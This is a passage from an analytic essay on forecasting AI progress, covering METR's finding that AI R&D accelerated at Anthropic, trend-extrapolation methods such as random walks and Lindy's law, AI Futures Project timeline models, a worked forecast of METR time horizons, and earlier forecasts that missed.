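Anthropic then let a small METR team work with its internal data for eleven weeks and interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was the main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the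 reason.

The result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone one could still argue for a single step up at Mythos and no change of slope, but Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to maintain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure matches the ratio from Epoch's public scores, so the field as a whole has probably sped up less than Anthropic.

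METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate rests partly on interviews and surveys that are hard to interpret. Employees using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive, far more than the change in the pace of progress. METR raised two further doubts, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders can't resolve either doubt because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

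People close to the subject were surprised again. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that AI companies would double the pace of their own research in early 2028, based on how useful models would be to AI researchers once the models' time horizons reached about six months. This reasoning gave grounds to expect a bend in the trend before one appeared on the chart, but the predicted date was more than a year too late.

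## Weighing the trend against a possible break

After choosing a curve and checking it for a break, a forecaster still has to decide how much to trust it. One procedure for turning a trendline into a probabilistic forecast has four steps.

1. Extend the trend from the latest value, and give it a range based on how far such forecasts have missed in the past.
2. Estimate how likely the trend is to change before the forecast date.
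3. Adjust that estimate for what is happening to the inputs, such as chips, money, researchers and data.
4. Work out where the metric would end up if the trend stalled, continued or sped up, give each outcome a weight, and combine them.

### How far plain extrapolation misses

The best evidence on past forecasting errors comes from the costs of ordinary products. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, milk and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in each record, they forecast later costs using only the six most recent ones, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

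Their rule is very plain. They took the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost and added it to the latest value once for each year ahead. The model behind it is a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average change + random shock

If a price comes out 20% lower than expected, every later forecast from the random walk model is 20% lower too, whereas a straight line fitted through the whole record implies that the price will drift back towards the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods. This is a reason to extend a trendline from the latest value rather than from the fitted line.

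Errors grow with distance because the shocks pile up, and because the forecaster's estimate of the average change is slightly wrong, which costs more with each year that passes. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

*K*² × (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ *m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a shock. The τ comes from the shocks and the τ² ÷ *m* from the error in the rate. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate *K* from only a few years. The table shows the typical miss when *K* is about 10%, so that a figure of 2 means the forecast is off by a factor of two.

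| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The actual squared errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks added up faster than independent ones would. Allowing for this raises the miss at ten years from 2.2-fold to roughly threefold.

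Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window to 16 yearly changes, beyond which few of their records were long enough. For METR's time horizons in 2026, by contrast, slopes fitted to recent models did better than the one going back to 2019. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict, with a *K* of roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. That is discouraging for AI, since the leading time horizon has grown faster than any cost in their data has fallen, including that of DNA sequencing. Their forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly, although there was little data at that distance.

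Some of the 53 records contain breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these separately, so their forecast errors already reflect the breaks that ordinarily occur in technology. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their middle estimate for 2030 was about 15 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. So even with 33 years of regular data, the 95% range for a forecast 17 years ahead covers a factor of more than fifty.

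Farmer and Lafond's study probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. They dropped 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged this from the complete records, which no forecaster at the time would have had. The forecast errors they report are therefore for technologies that turned out to keep improving, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that a technology will.

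Including a cause of progress in a forecast doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, relates cost to the total number of units made so far, on the theory that makers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with extrapolation over time. In the vast majority of cases, their errors were similar in size and direction. Production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so the two methods give nearly the same forecast.

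### How long should the trend last?

Those errors describe a typical technology, but a forecaster also wants the chance that one particular trend will change. Scott Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post about sigmoids offers a way to estimate it. Alexander thinks it is best to understand the process behind the trend, and that a forecaster who doesn't should default to Lindy's law, the rule that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is much more likely to erupt in the next hour than one that last erupted 100,000 years ago.

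The arithmetic assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. A trend that has already lasted *t* years will last at least *x* more only if the observer arrived during the first *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*) of its life. For a random arrival, the probability of that is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. There is an even chance that it lasts another seven. (Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The formula gives very long lives so much weight that the average is infinite.)

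The answer depends heavily on the starting date.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Ends within 1 year | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 7% | 12.5% | 26% |
| 2019, start of scaling | 7 years | 12.5% | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, the faster pace | 2 years | 33% | 50% | 71% |

These rows concern different trends, so they don't contradict one another. Progress through neural networks of some kind has lasted 14 years, and the faster pace that began around 2024 has lasted two. The faster pace could end at any time and leave the older trend intact. A forecaster therefore has to say which trend the forecast relies on before using the rule. A forecast made with the 131-day doubling time relies on the newest and least tested trend.

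Lindy's law also doesn't indicate whether a trend will speed up or slow down. Alexander uses it to estimate the time until a trend "changes shape", and a trend can change shape by getting steeper. Reading the 22% as the chance of a slowdown therefore overstates that chance, unless the trend cannot speed up.

The assumption that observers arrive at a random point in a trend is also doubtful. Forecasters began to study METR's chart because its line had become striking, and a trend is probably most striking when it is steepest, which for a sigmoid is halfway up. If so, the rule overestimates how long the trends that excite people will last. Alexander admits he does not know what the underlying distribution would mean for AI, and he uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who says the AI trend is about to stop should either produce a model of the process or explain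 why seven years of progress should be followed by much less than seven more.

### Forecasting from the inputs

The best-known model of the process comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group's AI Futures Model estimates how chips, human researchers and help from AI raise "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. It then predicts when effective compute will reach the level needed for certain milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

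The hard part is deciding how much effective compute that takes. The group first estimated it by extending METR's time horizons to a length that seemed long enough. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much this depended on the trendline. When METR's doubling time came down, the group shortened its own estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also cut the required horizon (at 80% success) from three years of work to one. His middle date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

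METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecast from this model, like one from the chart, therefore depends on whether the line bends upwards, which nobody knows. The forecast in the paper's title came from a simpler model with eight parameters.

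Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, and added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. They prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

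Kokotajlo's middle guesses for the simple version were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Starting from about 1.04, the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, takes 8.9 doublings and gives spring 2030. Keeping the starting uplift at 2 but using the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff gives November 2027.

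Kokotajlo took the similar dates from the three methods as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one. The same people chose the settings for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards confirming what they already believed. All three methods also rely on the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in it would shift all three dates together. The group made some allowance for such mistakes. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might have unknown flaws, and his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

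METR's report on Anthropic put the forecast out of date within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the settings of Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system good enough to replace a company's best human researchers, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

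They reached that date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran the full model many times with varying settings and kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The median date in those runs is February 2027, but it is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. I put the least weight on the February date, because in August the group thought such runs very unlikely.

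Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the chance of such a researcher in 2027 is a little below 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change a forecast date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out one of those inputs, computing power, as an explanation.

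Evidence about the inputs to AI progress makes a stall within a year less likely but doesn't come close to ruling it out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major brake on progress from algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

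### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict METR's 50% time horizon a year after Claude Mythos Preview. METR put that model's horizon at "at least 16 hours". Starting from 16 hours, the 131-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 6.9 in a year, to 110 hours, and the 196-day doubling time multiplies it by 3.6, to 58 hours. A forecaster who can't choose between the two doubling times might begin by giving each an even chance.

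Two other outcomes need a weight:

- In a stall, progress fades early in the year and the horizon ends at about 24 hours.
- In a speed-up, the horizon grows twice as fast as the 131-day line, in keeping with METR's estimate for Anthropic. It doubles about every 66 days and reaches 760 hours.

The weights are illustrative. The 10% for a stall is a little below the 12.5% that Lindy's law gives for any change within a year, because some changes are upward and METR saw nothing slowing the trend. The 20% for a speed-up reflects good evidence of one at a single company but weaker evidence for the whole field. A jump of the kind AI Impacts counted has no separate weight because, at one chance in a thousand a year, it would barely change the figures.

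*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* supports treating the speed-up as a steeper trend rather than a sudden jump. It argues that jumps happen when a technology can't work at all until every piece is in place, or when few people are working on it. Many people are working on AI, and a system that speeds up research a little is likely to come before one that speeds it up a lot.

Each outcome also needs a spread, because METR's starting figure for Mythos Preview is very uncertain and the pace varies from year to year. For each outcome, the table assumes about a two-thirds chance that the true horizon is within a factor of two of the central figure.

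| Forecast (hours) | 1 in 10 chance of being below | Median | 1 in 10 chance of being above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trendlines, equally weighted | 30 | 80 | 210 |
| With a 10% chance of a stall | 24 | 73 | 200 |
| With a 20% chance of a speed-up | 33 | 100 | 770 |
| With both | 25 | 93 | 770 |

The stall lowers the bottom of the range by a fifth and barely changes the rest. The speed-up raises the median by about a quarter and nearly quadruples the top of the range. With both included, the median is 13 hours above the plain forecast, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. The chance of a horizon longer than 160 hours (four working weeks) rises from 18% to 33%.

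The weights have little effect on the median. Raising the chance of a stall to 25% lowers it from 93 hours to 76 and leaves the top of the range unchanged. Halving the chance of a speed-up to 10% lowers the median to 81 hours, but it also halves the top of the range, to 380. The chance of a speed-up is therefore the most important weight to estimate for anyone preparing for the worst case. The average is a poor summary of the forecast because the speed-up accounts for 70% of it, despite having only a fifth of the weight.

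Farmer and Lafond's results provide a rough check. The two trendlines together imply about fivefold growth in a year. At that pace, the link they found between speed and unpredictability gives a range of roughly 16 to 390 hours around the same median of 80. Applying their results here is a stretch, because their data cover costs and include nothing that improved so quickly. But the wider range shows that the first row of the table is too narrow, even without considering AI improving itself. Adding the stall and the speed-up to this range would be a mistake, because it already includes ordinary breaks.

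The forecast will also be hard to score, because it starts at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

### The Olympiad bet

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano produced one clear test. In late 2021 they compared forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, and early the next year Christiano set out the terms of a bet that staked their reputations but no money. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

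Yudkowsky's forecast about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was closer than Christiano's. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

The result is weak evidence about trendlines. Yudkowsky thought an AI winning gold was twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved by only about 10% the other way. Both men thought gold was unlikely, so both underestimated the pace. Christiano based his figure on past questions and medal thresholds, not on extending a line, so his miss is better evidence about judging the difficulty of a milestone than about whether progress is smooth.

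Christiano believed progress would be smooth, but he never believed it would be slow. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or topples the government. He is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

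Ajeya Cotra nearly followed the procedure described above in January, when she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. She extended METR's long-run line and raised the result because the recent pace might be faster. Just over two weeks later, METR (2026) released its larger collection of tasks, along with a steeper slope. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to Cotra's figure.

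Cotra withdrew the forecast in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

The post also gives a reason why the line might bend upwards. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project splits fairly easily. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size by passing pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

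The second forecast was not clearly better than the first. Benjamin Todd's November estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models is inside Cotra's January range and far below the second forecast. No direct measurement can settle which forecast was better, but the episode is a reason not to rewrite a whole forecast after one noisy result. The January forecast was wrong mainly about how early in the year progress would come.

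### Forecasts that the line would flatten

Alexander's post collects failed forecasts that predicted a trend would level off too soon. Besides the sigmoid that missed METR's later results, it covers two series of official forecasts. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the fall would slow down. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that growth in new solar power would level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate.

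In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend couldn't continue forever, and Alexander notes that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened last year. But in edition after edition, the forecasters expected the change at about the time they were writing. The cases are good evidence against predicting a bend without a reason for its date, but they don't do much to show that trends usually continue, because Alexander chose them as examples of this mistake. Other trends did stop, including those in airspeed and the clock speeds of computer chips, and Farmer and Lafond found that very long extrapolations tended, if anything, to predict too much progress.

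### Forecasts that the line would steepen

People who expected a jump in AI progress have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress sped up but did not jump. His forecast for 2026 then turned out too low.

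*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, however, the same group judged that AI's contribution to research, the measure they care about most, was five months ahead of the scenario.

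These records can't be tallied into a score for either side. Forecasters mostly write about the misses that surprised them, so the cases are not a fair sample. The cases are also not independent. The same speed-up in 2026 surprised Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, so their misses are closer to one observation than three. Even if the cases were independent, a method that erred high and low equally often would have a one in eight chance of erring in the same direction four times in a row.
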